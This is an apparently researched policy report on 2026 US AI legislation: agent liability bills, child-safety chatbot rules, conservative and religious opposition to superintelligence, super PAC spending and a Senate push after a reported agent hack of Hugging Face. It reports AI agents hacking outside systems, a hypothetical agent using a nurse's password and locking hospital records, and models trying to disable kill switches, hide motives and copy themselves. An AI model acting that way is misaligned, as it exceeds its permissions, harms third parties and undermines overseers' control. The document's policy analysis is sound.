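An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools and accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, noted that it is harder to determine whether the law has been broken when an agent acts alone. The law generally punishes people who mean to get in without permission, and a company may not know what its agent is doing.

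Hawley and Murphy would fill this gap by basing liability on the company's conduct. Under their bill, as MeriTalk described it, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not put "reasonable safeguards" in place.

The leading developers would find it hard to deny knowing about their models' hacking skills, because they test those skills themselves. The Commerce Department also restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of those skills, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office. Most cases would therefore be about whether the developer had acted reasonably. A jury might ask whether the developer had sealed off its test environment,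 limited the agent's access to passwords and monitored what it did. It would probably also compare the developer with its competitors, so the standard would be weak if the whole industry were careless.

"Reason to know" is a low standard for a crime, close to ordinary carelessness, yet Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could face prison. Hawley had earlier described the criminal part more narrowly, as covering companies that know their agents are capable of crime. Neither version is strict liability, although Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, wrote that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability". Of the two bills, only the AI LEAD Act includes strict liability.

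The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer that committed, attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offence. States are already trying something similar under consumer protection law. Dickinson Wright reported that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. If he wins, the order would work much like a licensing requirement.

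### An agent in a hospital's computers

Suppose a billing company tells an AI agent to collect unpaid insurance claims from a hospital. The agent cannot open some of the records, so it finds a nurse's password in an old file and logs in with it, though nobody told it to break in. It then runs a command that locks the emergency department's records for six hours. A stroke patient gets treatment too late and loses the use of one arm, and the hospital spends $2 million on repairs.

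Under the existing hacking law, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone intended the break-in, but nobody intended it. The hospital would have the same problem if it sued, although its loss far exceeds the $5,000 the law requires for a civil claim.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer. To show careless design, she would have to prove that, more likely than not, the developer took too little care, a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and the flaw caused her injury. She could argue, for example, that the agent should have asked a person before using a password nobody had given it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that plaintiffs will point to missing guardrails and a lack of human approval for high-stakes actions. For strict liability, she would have to prove that the defect existed when the developer released the agent and that it caused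 her injury, but not that the developer was careless.

The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. That would be hard to believe after July 2026, and the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design. The developer might have more success blaming the hospital for leaving a password in an old file.

The billing company would probably have to pay only if the developer could not, because it did not modify the agent or intentionally misuse it. The hospital might get nothing under the AI LEAD Act. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general and leaves out companies. This may be a drafting mistake, but until Congress fixed it, the hospital would have to try to recover its $2 million under state law.

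Hawley and Murphy's bill would apply to the billing company if it had been reckless, which in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company was reckless, that it knowingly ran the agent, and that the agent caused the damage. The case would be strong if the company's logs showed the agent using someone else's password a week earlier and a manager had let it carry on. A company that gave an agent with a good record an ordinary task would probably be safe.

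To convict the developer, the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, that it lacked reasonable safeguards and, presumably, that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in. A civil plaintiff would have to prove the same things to a lower standard. The existing hacking law lets companies sue for their losses, so the hospital could sue too if the new bill relies on that right. The hospital would therefore do better under Hawley and Murphy's bill, while the patient would do better under Durbin's.

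### Whether damages can prevent a catastrophe

Some safety advocates want liability because a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Developers, who know their own models best, would have to choose the safeguards, so Congress would not need to know which ones work. Liability would also cover models too small for S. 2938 and injuries that testers failed to predict. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, arguing that the company cannot escape the consequences by saying "an AI did it". OpenAI is fighting the suit and points out that it slowed its development and held back a model that did not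 meet its safety standards.

Liability works well when the company can afford to pay for the damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard prevents $500 million in expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the accident should buy it.

Now suppose the accident would do $5 trillion of harm and the developer has only $100 billion. The same cut in risk is worth $50 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer, because it cannot lose more than it has. The developer would therefore refuse a safeguard that cost $2 billion. The threat of prison might persuade an executive to pay for it anyway, since bankruptcy doesn't protect anyone from prison. Congress could also require developers to carry insurance, but the AI LEAD Act does not. No court could remedy an accident that killed most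 of the people who could sue.

It may also be hard to tell who is responsible. Srinivasan (2026) pointed out that several developers' agents may work on one task, and proposed requiring a log entry whenever one agent passes work to another. Without these logs, a plaintiff may know that an agent did the damage but not whose agent it was.

For these reasons, people who fear catastrophe usually want the government to have powers it can use before or during an emergency. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told senators that evaluators should work inside companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its AI during certain catastrophic incidents. Lieu's office listed Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance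 for Secure AI among the bill's supporters. The House's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Someone can support these bills and still favor liability. If a developer has to pay for an attack on one hospital, it may fix a weakness that could have let its agents attack a power grid later. But this works only if small accidents come first, which nobody can guarantee.

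### Child safety and the number of cosponsors

Hawley's most popular AI bill, the GUARD Act, is about children. He introduced it on 28 October 2025 at a press conference with parents whose children had killed or hurt themselves after using chatbots, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The bill would ban minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or an emotional relationship. Companies would have to check that users of these companions were adults, and every chatbot would have to tell users that it was not human.

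The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 after rewriting it. The original required an account and an age check for nearly every chatbot, but the revised version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires them only for companion chatbots. The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 for each offence of knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conversations or pushes them towards suicide. Hostility to China appears in one clause, which forbids companies to hire age-checking contractors based there or in a few other adversary countries.

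Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks and blanket bans had already failed on social media. She preferred parental controls and safeguards against specific, documented harms. The committee's changes address part of her objection, but adults would still have to prove their age to use an AI companion.

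| Bill | Sponsor | Known cosponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321, cutting AI ties with China | Hawley (R) | None | In the Judiciary Committee, no vote |
| S. 2938, testing frontier models | Hawley (R) | Blumenthal (D), Blackburn (R) | In the Commerce Committee, no action by June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D) | Hawley (R) | In the Judiciary Committee, no vote by June 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R) | Murphy (D) | Announced in October 2026 |
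| GUARD Act | Hawley (R) | 13 Democrats, 6 Republicans | Through the Judiciary Committee, on the Senate's calendar since May 2026 |

The GUARD Act has wider support than S. 321 or S. 2938. Its cosponsors include Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, who led the resolution on chip exports to China, but neither has joined S. 321. Other bipartisan pairs of senators have written their own chatbot bills for children, including Republican John Curtis with Democrat Adam Schiff, and Republican Jon Husted with Democrat Andy Kim. Even so, the full Senate had not voted on the GUARD Act as of June 2026, according to CongressDocket's *GUARD Act*.

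Many Republicans seem willing to punish a company for harming a child but reluctant to let the public take AI companies to court. The GUARD Act gives injured families no right to sue. The US Attorney General could seek penalties, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to stop a violation. Hawley backed a right to sue in the AI LEAD Act and in his July 2025 bill on copyright and personal data, but each time he started with one Democratic partner and no other Republican. The AI Agent Accountability Act also began with one Democrat, but it is too recent for its list of cosponsors to show how much support it has.

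S. 321 is also a poor guide to how many senators are hostile to China, because it is so extreme. The full Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, a milder measure limiting chip sales, in October 2025, but had not passed the GUARD Act, a child-safety bill, by June 2026. So child safety has drawn more support than a complete break with China, but not more than limits on chip sales. Measures to prevent catastrophe have fewer declared supporters in the Senate, although Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act in the House.

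## Activists, religious conservatives and voters behind the senators

Few senators have cosponsored Hawley's bill on frontier models, but outside Congress, well-known figures on the American right have demanded far more than the bill contains, including a ban on superintelligence. They have made these demands alongside union leaders, Democrats and AI safety researchers, whose reasons are often quite different.

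### The National Conservatism conference of September 2025

On 4 September 2025, less than four weeks before he introduced S. 2938, Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a yearly meeting of the nationalist right. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), discussions of technology at earlier conferences covered censorship, economic concentration and American culture, but this time they were mainly about AI.

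Hawley attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. He argued that this belief explains much of Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI. *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes him as saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He thinks the United States rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He said that transhumanists despise people who do physical work for a living, and that AI gives more power to companies that already know almost everything about their customers. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once.

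In the speech, Hawley proposed measures that went well beyond his bills. He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, so that only a person could drive a truck or enter into a contract. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Americans would have property rights in some of their data, and states could still pass their own AI laws. He called protecting children the "lodestar".

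He spent one sentence on testing frontier models, saying the government should inspect them so that people could better understand "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He presented testing to this audience as a check on powerful companies and did not mention weapons or a model escaping human control, although both are in the bill he introduced later that month.

The pro-technology newsletter Faster, Please! complained that Hawley had described the AI revolution as mostly a transhumanist plot. The complaint is a little unfair, because he said AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", and truckers could lose their jobs without any plot. But it has some force, because a haulage company that buys self-driving trucks wants lower costs and probably has no interest in transhumanism.

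Other speakers were harsher, according to the conservative writer Brad Littlejohn's account of the conference in WORLD, *The right's looming war over AI*. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called AI developers "betrayers of our species", and the organiser Rachel Bovard said that a transhuman conservatism could not exist. Bannon came closest to the safety movement's worry. He granted that AI might bring great benefits, but said that nobody understood how bad the harm could be and that he did not want Silicon Valley to decide for everyone else.

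Michael Toscano, who directs a programme on families and technology at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, was more conciliatory about politics. He drew on Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that when market forces start to treat people as instruments, society organises to defend itself. Toscano wanted the Trump administration to bring both sides into government to negotiate. He also urged conservatives to learn from labour unions, which have long experience of dealing with new machines.

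Dean Ball spoke at the same session as Toscano and warned that "a tiny error could send us down a deeply wrong path". He later called S. 2938 a "veto point". He and Hawley could therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether the government should test it.

The activists sympathized with Bovard, Bannon and Hawley, but the president was paying attention to the technology companies. Later that day, Littlejohn noted, Trump hosted about two dozen technology leaders at the White House and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg.

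### How the speakers answered the China argument

Hawley, who had introduced S. 321 seven months earlier, mentioned China only once in his speech, when he listed victory over China among the promises of AI's promoters, along with enormous economic growth and saving the world. None of his proposals that day concerned Chinese technology or cutting ties with China.

Toscano said that Americans who accepted the slogan about beating China would have to give up everything else, including a happier future for their children. Bannon questioned whether the people building AI in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States.

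These answers make sense as replies to the tech right but would not satisfy a China hawk. Toscano did not deny that China might pull ahead, and a country that reserved driving and much office work for humans could well adopt AI more slowly than a rival that did not. Hawley could have connected his two aims by arguing that export controls or decoupling would protect the American lead while Congress regulated at home, but he did not.

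### From one demand to 33 principles

Seven weeks after the conference, Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

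*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text of the one-sentence statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

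The institute then tried to get a similar group to agree on a much longer text. About 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to an excerpt in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Conservative academics and church leaders sat beside union representatives and progressive organisers. The excerpt dates the meeting to early January 2026, but the agenda, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26–28 January. The agenda also credits the institute with writing the preamble.

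The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. It has 33 principles, which the coalition wrote in several workshops, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. The demand for a ban on superintelligence is there, in nearly the same words as in October. So are principles on subjects the earlier statement left out:

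- Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and developers must not design AI to copy itself or resist shutdown.
- Where it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, independent reviewers must examine it before development and have the power to prohibit it.
- Companies must test chatbots before release for harms such as encouraging suicide, and must not exploit children's emotional attachment.
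- Developers are liable for defects, and executives can face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.
- AI must not have legal personhood, and a few companies must not monopolise it.
- Changes that AI brings to work and civic life need democratic support.

The longer list gave more people a reason to join. Bannon, Beck and Rice endorsed it, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Toscano and Miller also signed.

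It also made endorsements harder to interpret. A union can sign because of the principles on work, and a family group because of those on children, without either thinking much about superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute supported the declaration's "animating vision" but said some provisions on liability and competition still needed elaboration. By contrast, everyone who signed in October endorsed a single policy.

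Both documents go further than S. 2938, which lets a developer release a model that fails every test. But a bill has to settle questions that the declaration leaves open, such as which agency would do the reviewing and whether federal rules would override state laws. Neither text mentions China, and the declaration's endorsers include a law firm in Beijing. The October demand applies to superintelligence built anywhere, but it includes no explanation of how the United States would stop a Chinese laboratory, so Bannon and Rice could sign without agreeing on an answer.

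### Made in God's image

Many of the religious signers begin from the claim in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that people therefore have a special place on Earth and are "not to be superseded by anything else". He considers this belief the main reason the right is suspicious of AI.

On this view, a person's worth comes from God and does not depend on intelligence or usefulness, so a machine that thinks better than people would not gain that worth. But someone who builds such a machine to replace or rule people is trying to take from them the place God gave them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, believes that developers want to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God", which he considers blasphemous. Hawley made a similar point at the conference,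 saying that people are "creatures, not deities". He added that human limits teach humility and compassion, so even a successful attempt to remove them would be a loss.

Safety researchers demand the same ban for reasons that don't depend on God or on humans being special. They argue that a system much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that a serious failure could be impossible to reverse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said the October statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He pointed out that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

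The difference would matter if researchers learned how to control superintelligence. That would answer Russell's objection but not Allen's, because a perfectly obedient machine could still be an idol. The October statement avoids this disagreement by requiring both that scientists judge superintelligence safe and that the public consent. People with religious objections could therefore still refuse after the scientists were satisfied.

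Safety researchers and religious critics can also disagree about systems that exist now. A program that is good only at designing viruses would alarm a safety researcher, but it hardly challenges humanity's place in creation. Religious critics often worry about more ordinary uses. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who trains other pastors, lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write one, because he thinks the content should come from the preacher's own mind and heart.

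Not all religious conservatives want AI to slow down, either. Grenell and other ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly". Pope Leo XIV has written that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), an article in the populist-right magazine Chronicles, quoted this remark with approval. It argued that nobody could stop AI and that the humane course was to limit its worst effects. It also placed Vice President JD Vance among the transhumanists, complained that the right was avoiding the subject, and noted that Bannon had not yet been willing to attack Vance.

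The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore combines the religious and safety arguments. He favors powerful tools for curing diseases but called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Evidence that the danger was smaller than signers like him thought would weaken their safety argument but not their religious one.

### The groups that bring safety advocates and conservatives together

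Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI is one of three groups that appear repeatedly in Hawley's and Blackburn's campaigns. Its communications chief, Peyton Hornberger, divides worries about AI into immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis, and long-term threats to human existence. This lets the Alliance work with parents who care only about chatbots. The other two groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the AI Policy Network, describe themselves as bipartisan. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. Mark Beall, who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, signed the October statement and said that when researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen".

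These groups speak warmly of their conservative allies. Chris MacKenzie of ARI said Hawley was among the first lawmakers to demand an end to the moratorium, before Bannon called Blackburn's office. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The investor Roger McNamee, for example, fiercely criticizes AI companies, but he told Woolf that a program applying statistics to old data could threaten humanity only by causing mass unemployment and then a revolution.

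The institute has adapted its work to suit these allies. In February 2026 it began a campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million and advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The next month it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work is useful to families with troubled teenagers but has little to do with superintelligence.

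The safety movement's funding is awkward for its alliance with populists. The movement's most influential donors have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and both invested early in Anthropic. This does not show that they fund the Alliance, ARI or the AI Policy Network, but David Sacks and other opponents use such connections to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wants rules that would favor Anthropic over its competitors. Some people inside the movement also worry about the connections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates were trying to help the laboratories but said that many could become "too cozy" with them. Populists who distrust all big technology companies have reason to share that worry.

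### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework with light rules. Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart set up the other, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Meta launched its own group to fight state AI rules.

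| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had given half of Public First's money. Public First has also taken millions from undisclosed donors, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and date from when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president.

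Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In Republican primaries it often supported people whom Trump had already endorsed. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) named three of them in Senate races, in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Trump's endorsement alone could have been enough for them to win. Money probably mattered more in the Republican House primary in Montana that Al Olszewski lost by 30 points, after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

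The most expensive fight was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's law on frontier AI, and he lost although Public First spent $15 million to help him. But Leading the Future lost some donor support as a result of its victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

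In November, Republicans in competitive races did badly regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a strongly Republican state. Two of its House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies, had spent over $1 million against Flint. Several Republicans whom Public First supported through an affiliate lost too, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. Public First's network had hoped to show Republican senators that supporting AI rules was safe, but it had few new Republican winners to cite.

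The advertisements are a poor guide to what voters think of AI, because many did not mention it. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks, but one advertisement for her quoted Trump's praise and did not mention AI. A Leading the Future advertisement in Texas referred only to American technology investment and the race to beat China. Both networks also largely stayed out of the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

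A donation does not guarantee a politician's vote either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Still, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, fairly pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry can therefore lose many races and still stop a bill.

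### What Republican voters want

The clearest figures on Trump's voters come from a survey in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). On 19–20 February 2026, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters online to choose between two approaches to AI. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children are protected and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI develops quickly, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Trump voters preferred the first by 73 percent to 14 percent, and 89 percent of Harris voters chose it.

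The margin of error is 4.7 points for the whole sample and would be nearly 7 for Trump voters alone if they were half of it, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The wording is a bigger problem, because the first approach combines several things that almost everyone likes and mentions no drawbacks. The institute was also testing principles it was about to publish. The poll is therefore good evidence that most Trump voters reject a policy of speed with few rules, but weak evidence that they would support any particular bill.

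In a September 2025 Gallup poll that Gold cited, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-protection rules for AI even if development slowed. But slower development is an abstract drawback, and someone could accept it and still change their mind if a candidate told them that China would get ahead. In November 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that 52 percent of all Americans felt that way by June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Beall, who welcomes such numbers, admitted that the unease could come from "a whole bunch of different things".

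The exit polls of November 2026 have the same problem. In NBC's poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that wording does not distinguish voters who fear losing control of AI from those who fear higher electricity bills. The same poll found that 76 percent opposed a new data centre in their community, and voters backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

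Republican voters share this opposition. Most did not want a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Earlier CBS polling traced the objections to concerns about the environment and local resources. People who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected more harm than good, though concerns about jobs or children could lead someone to that view.

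When pollsters ask about superintelligence, people do favor caution. In the February survey, 69 percent of all voters agreed with banning it until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and only 9 percent disagreed. In another poll from the institute, released with the October 2025 statement, 64 percent also wanted to wait. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he announced that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent had supported the current unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else, including people with no opinion, as opponents of a race.

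People can also agree with a statement in a survey without caring much about it. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI safety, found that people rank the threat to human existence last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. These polls give a Republican senator good reason to think that voters would forgive a vote for testing frontier models, but less reason to think that they would punish him for ignoring the bill. Many more voters would probably contact him about a data centre than about the bill.

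## The push for a Senate vote in autumn 2026

S. 2938 had its best chance of a vote in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September AI companies had disclosed several other cases of their most advanced models hacking outside companies and government websites, Roll Call reported.

Some of the starkest warnings came from people at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, Kapko reported for the news site CyberScoop. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind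 and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday.

Populists could now point to careless companies, China hawks could point to a weapon that an adversary might copy, and people who feared catastrophe could point to AI agents that their developers had failed to control. If the alliance behind S. 2938 could not get a vote under these conditions, it probably would not get one until a worse accident happened.

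### The letter and the leaders' positions

Hawley began by writing to Altman on 9 September to open a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew their agents had gone rogue. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who thought AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. But the question he put to Altman, as Kapko reported it, was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

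Less than a week later, he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". The passages Solender quoted on 15 September concern attacks on computer systems and do not mention extinction or lost jobs. This focus was sensible because the attacks had already happened and a senator could worry about them for any of the three reasons.

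The timing was poor because the House had one week left before a recess that would last until after the November elections. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and could not rush AI legislation.

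John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more open to a law. He told reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", Reuters reported. But he was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Thune decided which bills reached the Senate floor, and though he shared some of Hawley and Blumenthal's aims, he had little reason to give their bill time there.

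That same Monday, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. He said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a hint that he would not sign new rules. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

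John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had expected "baby steps" in 2023, planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrow bill requiring AI to have a "kill switch" that the companies themselves controlled. He would seek unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them. Kennedy's bill has a technical weakness. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that AI models have already tried to disable such switches, hide their motives and copy themselves elsewhere. A month later, Congress still had not passed a federal AI law.

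Hawley and Blumenthal could win over Republicans on other AI bills. In April the Judiciary Committee approved their GUARD Act on children's chatbots 22–0, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Cruz voted for it, although he wanted changes and had just introduced his own chatbot bill. He was slower to act on frontier models. Stan reported that before the August recess Cruz cancelled a committee session on the bill he was negotiating, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

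### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley could not hold a hearing in Cruz's committee, but he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee whose jurisdiction includes disaster management. He held a hearing there on 30 September on the national-security risks of rogue AI agents.

Three of the five witnesses work on the dangers of advanced AI: Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI agents can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial computer systems. Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

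Hobbhahn wanted developers to preserve an agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, so that investigators could trace what it did and why. Ohm thought courts could already do much with state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. That partly supports Trump's claim that existing powers are adequate, but Ohm also asked Congress for strict liability.

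Hawley wanted to treat AI agents like any other product. If a company built one recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, he said, "then it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He used the hearing to promote the liability bill that became the AI Agent Accountability Act, while Blumenthal, according to Roll Call, urged senators to support S. 2938.

Hawley also said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Three weeks earlier he had quoted researchers who thought it did, but a senator can investigate a warning without believing it. His uncertainty is arguably a better reason for S. 2938 than for a liability bill. Government testing could show whether a model might escape human control before it did any damage, whereas a lawsuit would come only afterward.

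He was much more certain about the companies. MeriTalk reported that he accused AI executives of supporting proposals that would exempt them from antitrust law, allow them to work together and let them help write the regulations. "No to the antitrust exemption," he said. "No to them writing the regulations. No to them colluding any further."

The antitrust exemption matters because a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. Its managers would rather every laboratory slowed down together, but competitors who agree to limit what they develop or sell may be breaking antitrust law. People who fear catastrophe may see an exemption as the quickest way to a slowdown, since it needs no new testing agency, while opponents of Big Tech may see it as a way for a few rich companies to form a cartel in the name of safety. A law that slowed every developer equally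 would make the exemption unnecessary, but S. 2938 sets no limit on the pace of development.

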